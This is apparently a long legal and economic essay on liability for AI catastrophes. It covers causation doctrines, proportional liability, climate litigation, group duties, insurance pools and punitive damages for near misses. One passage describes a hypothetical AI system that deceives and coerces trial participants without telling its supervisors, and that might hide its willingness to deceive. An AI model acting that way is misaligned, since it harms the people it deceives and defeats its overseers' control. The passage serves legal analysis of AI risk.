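Neither test helps if the evidence is missing. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The chance was 50 percent for each hunter, so Summers could not show that either was more likely than not to have shot him. The California Supreme Court made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. It reasoned that both had been careless, and that it was better for one of them to pay too much than for an innocent man to receive nothing.

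In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court adapted this reasoning to about 200 companies that had made DES, a drug doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later, and most could not discover whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it showed that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Over many cases, a company with 20 percent of sales would pay for roughly 20 percent of the injuries, which is about what it had caused.

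This worked because the pills were chemically the same, so market share was a fair measure of the danger each company had created. New York's highest court refused to use the method for handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns differ and their makers marketed them differently. AI models differ too, so a developer with 60 percent of users and excellent safeguards may have created less danger than one with 10 percent of users and no safeguards. A court would need evidence of which models could have given the help and how often each refused.

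English courts reached a related rule in asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had inhaled fibres while working for several careless employers and developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Medical science could not establish which employer's fibres had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that a claimant need only show that an employer had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it added that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Many old employers no longer existed, so families stood to lose part of their compensation. Within three months, Parliament restored each employer's full liability for mesothelioma.

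English courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow. Whether it could cover AI would depend partly on how similar the risks were. Three models that each gave the same instructions for disabling a substation are fairly similar to three employers that each exposed a worker to asbestos. If the harm instead involved a model that wrote the code, a leaked password and an unrepaired flaw, the risks would be different in kind, and a court could treat them as ordinary contributions to one event.

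### A $10 billion loss and three models

Suppose an attack causes a loss of $10 billion. The attacker had help from exactly one of three models, made by developers A, B and C. On the best evidence, there is a 60 percent chance that the model was A's, a 30 percent chance that it was B's and a 10 percent chance that it was C's. All three developers had carelessly left out the same safeguard.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
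|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $10bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportional liability | $6bn | $3bn | $1bn |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $10bn | Up to $10bn | Up to $10bn |

To see how each rule affects behaviour, suppose there is a 1 percent chance of such an attack each year. The expected loss is then $100 million a year, of which A's model accounts for $60 million, B's for $30 million and C's for $10 million.

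If courts hold a developer liable only when it is more likely than not to have helped, A expects to pay the full $100 million and the others nothing. C would not spend even $2 million on a safeguard that removed all $10 million of its expected harm. The rule also distorts A's choices. If A cut its own expected harm from $60 million to $40 million, it would account for exactly half of the remaining $80 million, so no developer would be more likely than not to have helped, and the victims would get nothing. A would be willing to spend up to $100 million to reach that point, although the public would benefit by only $20 million, and would have no reason to reduce the harm further.

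Under proportional liability, each developer expects to pay for exactly the harm its model causes, so C buys the $2 million safeguard and B would spend up to $30 million to remove its danger. But in any single case, two of the three developers must pay for an attack in which they had no part. Their payments are hard to defend as compensation for harm they did, but easier to defend as a charge for carelessly imposing a risk. If attacks recur, each developer's total payments will roughly match the harm its model caused. Since an attack this large may happen only once, a lot depends on the probability estimates. Raising C's probability from 10 to 20 percent would cost it another billion dollars.

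Joint liability, the approach in *Summers*, protects the victims best. If all three developers can pay and then recover shares from one another according to the probabilities, the result is the same as under proportional liability. But if A and B are bankrupt, C must pay for everything. If C foresaw this, it would expect to pay $100 million a year for $10 million of expected harm, and it might withdraw a model worth $50 million a year to the public. It would also have a reason to press for common safety standards, because its rivals' carelessness could ruin it.

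Proportional liability therefore gives developers the best incentives of the three, provided they can pay and the probabilities are reasonably accurate. Better records would improve the estimates. If C could prove from its logs that its model was not involved, the probabilities for A and B would rise to about 67 and 33 percent, and they would owe about $6.7 billion and $3.3 billion. But the developer whose model did help would have a reason to destroy its logs, because it would owe $10 billion if the logs survived and only a share if they didn't. To prevent this, a legislature could require developers of hosted models to keep logs for a fixed period and make any developer that destroyed them liable for the whole loss.

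### A share of climate harm

The German climate case *Lliuya v RWE* was an attempt to make one contributor among millions pay its share. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house below a glacial lake that is growing as the ice melts. Fearing a flood, he sued RWE, a German energy company, in 2015. He sought 0.38 percent of the cost of protecting his property, or about €17,000, based on his final estimate of RWE's share of global industrial emissions.

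The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court applied the but-for test and found that the flood risk would exist even without RWE. It also thought that emissions from different companies mix so completely that nobody can trace a particular harm to one of them. The higher court in Hamm disagreed, and in 2017 it ordered evidence on questions including whether RWE's share of the cause could be measured (Oberlandesgericht Hamm, 2017).

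Its judgment came on 28 May 2025. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the judges counted RWE's emissions as a necessary condition of the alleged harm, and held that other contributors did not change this. RWE had argued that its emissions were a negligible part of the total. The court replied that they should be compared with those of other individual emitters. No single emitter had contributed more than 3.6 percent, and RWE's share was about a tenth of the largest emitter's.

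The court held RWE responsible partly because it had chosen to build and run the power stations, controlled them and profited from them, all of which are common grounds for a duty. *Das Ende der Verantwortungslosigkeit* (Klein and Peters, 2025), written for the group that supported the claim, quotes this part of the court's reasoning. The court also found that RWE's permits to emit were no defence, and that it could have known of the danger since the mid-1960s because a large company has to keep up with the science of its own industry.

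Lliuya still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 percent, which the judges considered too low to be a serious threat. This part of the ruling would be a poor model for catastrophic harm because it depends only on how likely the harm is, while Learned Hand's formula also includes how bad it would be.

Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025) points out that the court's statements on liability are not binding because they were not needed to decide the case. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) notes in *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025) that higher courts in Munich and Stuttgart had dismissed climate claims because the companies had broken no law. RWE (2025) warned that such liability would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

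A new case may test the principle. On 22 December 2025, 39 Pakistani farmers sued RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials for about €1 million over the 2022 floods. The farmers attribute 0.68 percent of industrial emissions to RWE and 0.12 percent to Heidelberg Materials, according to Gulf News' *Pakistan farmers in long fight to make German firms pay*, and both companies deny wrongdoing. No court had found either company liable when Outlook India's *Can Germany's Industrial Giants Be Made To Answer* reported on the suit. Because the farmers have already suffered their losses, they don't have to show how likely a future flood is, but they do have to prove how much of the damage came from climate change.

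Comparing each party's contribution with the others' would count strongly against frontier AI developers, because there are so few of them. But their shares would be much harder to measure than those of carbon emitters. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, whereas two models with equal numbers of users may contribute very differently to fraud or to distrust of the news. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a court would also have to separate the effects of AI from those of politics and economic decline. The reasoning in *Lliuya* is more useful for harmful acts that can be counted, such as fraudulent calls made with each company's voice model.

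### Contributions too small to notice

RWE argued that if it was liable, every motorist would be too. The presiding judge firmly rejected this because only significant emitters can be liable. Motorists are therefore not liable, but they may still be doing something wrong.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that none of the moral principles he examined clearly condemns taking a large, inefficient car for a drive on a sunny Sunday, purely for fun. Climate change will happen whether or not the driver goes, and one drive could not cause it or make any storm or drought worse. Sinnott-Armstrong still thought that governments have to solve climate change and that citizens should press them to, which is close to Young's view of shared responsibility.

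Derek Parfit had already devised the best-known case against such reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

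It would be absurd to say that the new method made the torture innocent. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no perceptible difference on its own can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A defender of the Sunday driver can answer that the torturers intend the agony and share a plan, while motorists have no plan and wish nobody harm. That difference affects how much blame each group deserves, but it matters less to whether they should stop, because the victims need the switches left alone whatever the torturers intend.

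Shelly Kagan replied in 2011 that when harm comes in steps, a tiny contribution is a small chance of a large effect and shouldn't be counted as nothing. If a shop orders chickens 25 at a time, most customers who buy one have no effect on how many chickens die, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. The expected effect of each purchase is therefore one more dead chicken. Julia Nefsky objected in 2012 that some harms may have no such steps. The torture victim's pain may grow so smoothly that no press of the button triggers anything. Kagan's supporters can reply that if a thousand presses cause agony and zero presses cause no pain, some of the presses must make the pain worse, even if the victim can't tell which.

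Kagan's argument seems sound for many ordinary uses of AI, where the effects come in steps. One more subscription probably changes nothing, but it could be the one that leads a company to build another data centre. The expected harm to others may still be tiny, and the subscriber's benefit from the model may outweigh it. Using a model to post one fake video for fun is much harder to justify, since the benefit is trivial.

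A frontier developer can't excuse itself with any of these arguments about tiny contributions. If five companies make nearly all the most capable models, each is closer to an RWE that produced a fifth of the world's emissions than to a Sunday driver.

### Duties that belong to a group

Sometimes only a group can do what is needed. No single employee can withdraw a model from the market, and no single company can make the whole industry wait. Whether the group itself can have the duty depends largely on whether it can make decisions.

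Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can have views that differ from its members'. Suppose three directors agree that they should release a model only if its safety tests were sound and its safeguards work.

| | Were the tests sound? | Do the safeguards work? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
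| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition and accepts the result, it releases the model even though two of the three directors think it should not. Those two can say they opposed the release, and the third can say he could not have brought it about alone. But the company made the decision through a procedure it had chosen and could have changed, so it makes sense to hold the company to a duty that none of the three could have performed alone.

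English criminal law was slow to accept that an organisation can be guilty when no senior person in it is. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, prosecutors charged its operator with manslaughter. The case failed in 1990 because the law then required a senior person to be personally guilty, and the judge would not add together the failings of several people. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 now makes an organisation guilty if a gross failure in the way it manages its activities causes a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. An AI company could similarly have one team that knows what a model can do and another that knows what a customer is planning. Neither team alone would know enough to give a warning, but the company would if it had arranged for them to talk.

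A company's duty has to create duties for particular people inside it. If a developer must withdraw a dangerous model, its chief executive must give the order and its engineers must carry it out. Without these individual duties, a duty on the company might let everyone inside it relax, and Thompson's objection to blaming whole organisations would apply.

Frontier developers as a whole have no shared board or vote, so if "the AI industry" had a duty to slow down, it is unclear who would be breaching it. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even strangers can be to blame for not organising themselves when the need is obvious, as when several people watch an assault that any three of them could stop together. Stephanie Collins concluded in 2013 that an unorganised collection of people has no duties, but that each member may have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that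 could act.

For AI developers, those steps could include sharing information about hazards, supporting a common regulator and agreeing to inspections that apply to all of them. Competition law limits what they can agree among themselves, but it doesn't stop them from asking a legislature for binding rules. A company that lobbied against every such rule could not fairly excuse itself by saying that only the whole industry could have prevented the harm.

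## Harms too large for any company to pay for

Even if a court works out who caused an AI disaster and divides the loss fairly, the victims may go unpaid because the companies don't have the money. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic may have cost the United States $16 trillion. No company could pay for a loss as large as the pandemic's, though the richest technology companies could perhaps cover one the size of Katrina's.

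Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a party has less reason to be careful and that its victims receive too little compensation.

### Why companies ignore losses they could not pay

Someone who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so in Shavell's model he takes no more care than if the harm were $30,000. Suppose a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If the accident would cause harm L, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

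x + p(x) × L

A company with assets A and no insurance instead minimises

x + p(x) × min(A, L)

where min(A, L) is the smaller of its assets and the harm.

Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society's expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution is worthwhile. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. It would decline to spend $2 billion to save $0.5 billion.

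The same limit encourages companies to do things they should not do at all. If a model would earn its developer $3 billion but carried a 0.5 percent chance of the disaster, the developer would release it, even though the expected harm is $5 billion.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the developer's expected loss, so the developer would need more than $400 billion at stake to pay for it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it would compare the $2 billion cost with 1 percent of its assets and pay if it had more than $200 billion. This advantage disappears if courts don't recognise the precaution as part of reasonable care, or if victims can't prove that the developer skipped it.

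A developer may also have less to lose than its market value suggests. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that AI start-ups own mostly algorithms, brands and know-how, which are hard to sell after a collapse, and their staff can leave. A rich parent company could put its riskiest work in a poor subsidiary. Shavell suggests holding the parent liable too. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do this if the parent had day-to-day control over developing or releasing models.

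There is good evidence from other industries that companies behave this way. When Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds, the economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6 percent of them left the market, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and that pollution fell.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would make the rest of the AI industry pay whatever the responsible company could not. He bases this proposal on the American system of guaranty associations, in which solvent insurers cover the claims owed by an insurer that has failed.

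Suppose five developers, each worth $100 billion, are jointly liable for the $1 trillion disaster. Together they could lose $500 billion, so halving the risk would save them $2.5 billion, which is more than the $2 billion the precaution costs. But the developer that has to take the precaution would save only $500 million itself, so the other four would have to threaten it or contribute at least $1.5 billion between them. They could afford $375 million each, since each would save $500 million. But if one of them refused to pay, the remaining four companies would save only as much as they spent. The group would also reject a $3 billion precaution, although it would save society $5 billion.

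The scheme needs a rule for when the rivals start to pay. Under the simplest rule, exhaustion, they owe nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. Friedman worries that this could destroy a company just when its expertise is needed to prevent further harm, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum or a decision by a public authority.

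The scheme also needs a rule for dividing the bill. Friedman would base each company's share on its riskiness. In a $300 billion disaster, the responsible company would pay its $100 billion and the other four would owe the remaining $200 billion. If their shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would pay $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. He suggests estimating riskiness from a company's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. But these measure size more than care, so a developer that spent $2 billion on safeguards would owe the same share as before. Adding test results and security audits to the formula would fix this, but a regulator would then have to judge each company's safety, which Friedman hopes to leave largely to the companies.

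He expects developers to watch one another because they understand the technology better than officials do. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling models, or form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Many large American law firms already insure themselves this way even though they compete for clients. A mutual could offer more cover to members with better safeguards, and its auditors could inspect unreleased models without passing secrets to rivals.

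An obvious objection is moral hazard, which means taking more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman replies that the public already bears whatever a bankrupt company can't pay, and that rivals would be better placed to object. This is convincing if rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, because that company still loses everything first. It is much less convincing if rivals start paying sooner. If they took over after the first $20 billion, the precaution would save the developer only $0.1 billion instead of $0.5 billion.

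Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust review, but he would add an explicit exemption to be sure. The exemption seems necessary, since the Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification when engineers restricted competitive bidding. The exemption should cover audits and safety standards but not prices.

Two problems remain. The responsible company's rivals will have nothing to fear unless courts first hold that company liable. And a large enough disaster would bankrupt the careful developers as well as the careless one.

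### The nuclear industry's pool

American nuclear law also makes companies share one another's losses, but it limits how much each must pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that one site's insurance and the contributions for 95 reactors total $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full contribution would take nearly seven years to collect. If the damage exceeds the total, Congress has promised only to consider whether more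 help is needed.

Many countries make the nuclear operator solely liable, whether or not it was careless, so that victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. Lawyers call this channelling. The United States has a similar system, in which the operator's cover pays for anyone found liable, and its pool of money for claims is unusually large. Canada sets an operator's liability for a commercial power reactor at 1 billion Canadian dollars, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2026).

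The arrangement worked well after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But the accident released little radiation. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including decommissioning the plant, at more than 20 trillion yen. That is well over $100 billion, several times the whole American pool.

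A capped pool does little to encourage precautions against the worst disasters. If the AI industry could lose at most $16 billion, halving a 1 percent risk would reduce its expected losses by $80 million, so it would not spend $2 billion on that reduction. Weil argues that the cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Nuclear safety also relies on licences and inspections, and he doubts that regulators could yet write comparable rules for frontier AI.

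The pool may still have given owners a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. The companies also feared that a second accident would close the whole industry, so the pool can't fully explain why they set up these inspections.

Five AI developers could match the nuclear pool by promising $3.2 billion each. The law would have to define which events qualified for payment, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". These incidents may also be harder to confirm than nuclear ones, because inspectors can measure radiation but may never learn whether a model helped someone make a virus.

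### When insurers make companies safer

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues from the nuclear precedent that AI developers should also be required to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks and encourage safer design, although Trout doesn't claim that they could replace regulators.

Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, shows that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can check the developer's precautions. Full insurance against the $1 trillion disaster would cost at least $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. If the insurer can check, the developer will spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in premiums. If the insurer can't, the premium is the same either way, so a fully insured developer has no financial reason to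 take care, and compulsory insurance would make the danger worse. Shavell finds that requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets may be better in that case. But such a rule can exclude useful companies that could afford the expected harm but not the largest possible loss.

Insurers do not yet seem able to judge how well their customers manage AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, though, only one in five claimed to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Most insurers cover AI risks only by accident, under policies that neither mention nor price them. Past claims are a poor guide because the technology changes so quickly, so Trout and colleagues want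 insurers to test AI systems directly, as they already test computer networks. They also warn that three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single fault could lead to many claims at once.

In his 2025 article, Trout concludes that insurance improves safety most for rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers tend to punish a company whose products injure them, but they put less pressure on it to protect strangers. He would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes but not smaller harms, preferably through one specialised mutual insurer. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Trout works for an AI insurance company that might benefit from such a requirement, though it did not fund the research.

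One estimate puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at about $20 billion, which would do little about a $1 trillion disaster. All American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion. A $20 billion policy would also give a company little financial reason to prevent such a disaster, since a precaution costing $2 billion could cut the premium by only about $100 million. The largest technology companies could already pay $20 billion themselves, so for them the main benefits of insurance would be an outside check on overconfidence and pooled funding for safety research.

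Only a government could cover more. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on the risk they create. In the example, the developer could not pay $900 billion of the loss. The government would charge it 1 percent of that, or $9 billion, and halve the fee if it took the precaution. The developer would then save $4.5 billion in fees and $0.5 billion of its own expected loss. Together, these savings equal the precaution's full $5 billion benefit to society. The fee would influence the developer before anything went wrong, but someone would have to estimate the 1 percent, and a mistake could make the fee far too high or too low.

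### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from events too large for anyone to compensate. He would charge companies for disasters that nearly happened by letting juries add punitive damages when a smaller injury shows that a company had taken such a risk.

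In one hypothetical case, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people without telling its supervisors. Some patients become seriously ill and sue. The company has been lucky, because a more cautious system might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do far more damage. Ordinary damages would pay for the patients' injuries, and punitive damages would charge the company for the risk of that greater harm.

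The formula for one patient's punitive damages, S, appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm that nobody could compensate | A one-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths, at $10 million per life: $80 billion |
| C_P | This patient's ordinary damages | $2 million |
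| C_T | Total compensable harm expected before release | A 10 percent chance of $400 million: $40 million |
| E_P | How far preventing this patient's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk | 1 |
| E_A | The average of E_P across all compensable harms | 1 |

E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the patient's risk also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent. The largest awards therefore go to incidents that resemble the feared catastrophe.

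The patient in the table would receive $4 billion, and all the patients together $800 billion. The company had only a 10 percent chance of having to pay this, so its expected bill was $80 billion, equal to the uninsurable harm it was expected to cause. Weil also suggests that courts could estimate C_T from the harm the system actually did. In this example C_T would then be $400 million, the punitive damages would fall to $80 billion, and the expected bill would fall to $8 billion. The formula works as he intends only if courts use the harm expected before release.

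To estimate N, evaluators would list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would multiply the chance that the system was capable of it by the chance that a capable system would do it. For example, a 1 percent chance and a 0.01 percent chance give a combined chance of one in a million. The estimate should include only what a reasonable company could have known when it trained or released the system. Experts would disagree enormously about these numbers, and a small change in either could cost billions.

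No company could pay $800 billion, so the judgment-proof problem returns unless near misses are common. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $20 billion, the limit would be $20 trillion, but it would fall to $200 billion with only ten near misses per catastrophe. He would consider requiring government approval for models, as for new drugs, if near misses turned out to be rare.

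Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and relies on E_P to limit the problem. E_P would help only if juries could tell which small incidents were connected to catastrophe.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The patient's award would be 2,000 times the ordinary damages. Courts have sometimes considered harm that might have happened, but hardly on this scale. A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by replacing the award with a fee or civil penalty.

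A theoretical model by Chen and other economists partly supports Weil's argument. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society. But when companies need to do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability doesn't produce the best result, and regulation can work better.

### After extinction, and before any harm

Nobody could be compensated after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or pay. A disaster that destroyed the courts would also make compensation impossible. Extinction would kill a developer's staff too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But a company's 5,000 employees would be less than a millionth of the people whose lives were at stake.

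Kang (2026) asked in Law360 whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. A court can issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, but judges are reluctant to issue one based on a prediction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

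In 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, saying that speculative fear of future harm did not give anyone the right to sue.

Judges will sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste dump above an old coal mine and remove the waste. Experts had testified that the ground would sink and might release the chemicals, and the court thought serious harm highly probable.

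Few claims about AI catastrophe could meet that standard. It protects companies from lawsuits based on far-fetched theories but, like the German ruling in *Lliuya*, does not take into account how bad the harm would be.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would let a state attorney general seek an injunction, so no citizen would have to prove that they were personally in danger. But it makes developers liable only for catastrophes that have happened, and doesn't specify what the attorney general would have to prove to get an injunction before one happens. It also doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold assets.

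### Duties that must apply before the event

Liability can still encourage care when the responsible company could pay for the harm. For larger disasters, the law has to require the precaution and penalise a company that skips it, even if nothing goes wrong. In the first example, the precaution would cost the developer $1.5 billion more than it would save the company. A penalty above $1.5 billion would make the precaution worthwhile for the developer if it were sure to be caught skipping it. If it had only an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion. A company worth $100 billion could pay either amount.

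Most current and proposed penalties are too small to motivate a precaution this expensive. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Under the proposed Frontier Act, a developer that ignored a 90-day order would face at most $900 million for a single continuing violation. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would exceed $1.5 billion only for a company with turnover above $50 billion. A developer may gain more from proceeding with a release or an internal test than it would lose in fines, so regulators also need the power to stop either one.

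The duties that need this kind of enforcement are testing for catastrophic capabilities, protecting model weights from theft, installing safeguards, and waiting when the safeguards are inadequate. Ramakrishnan sees an urgent need for independent oversight in advance. Criminal penalties could support these duties because, as Shavell notes, people with too little money to fear a lawsuit may still fear prison. Threatening prison would be fair for executives who knowingly conceal a danger or disobey an order to stop, but not for engineers who misjudge a difficult test.

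Shavell also identified a weakness in regulation. A company that follows every rule pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may release models that are not worth that risk. Developers should therefore have to show before release that they can pay for a specified amount of harm. They should also have to pay a fee for the danger beyond that amount, if anyone can estimate it credibly. Weil proposes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Until insurers can observe developers' precautions, legislators should let developers meet such a requirement with their own assets.

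The duty to warn must also begin when a company discovers the danger, or the regulator will not know in time to order the precaution.
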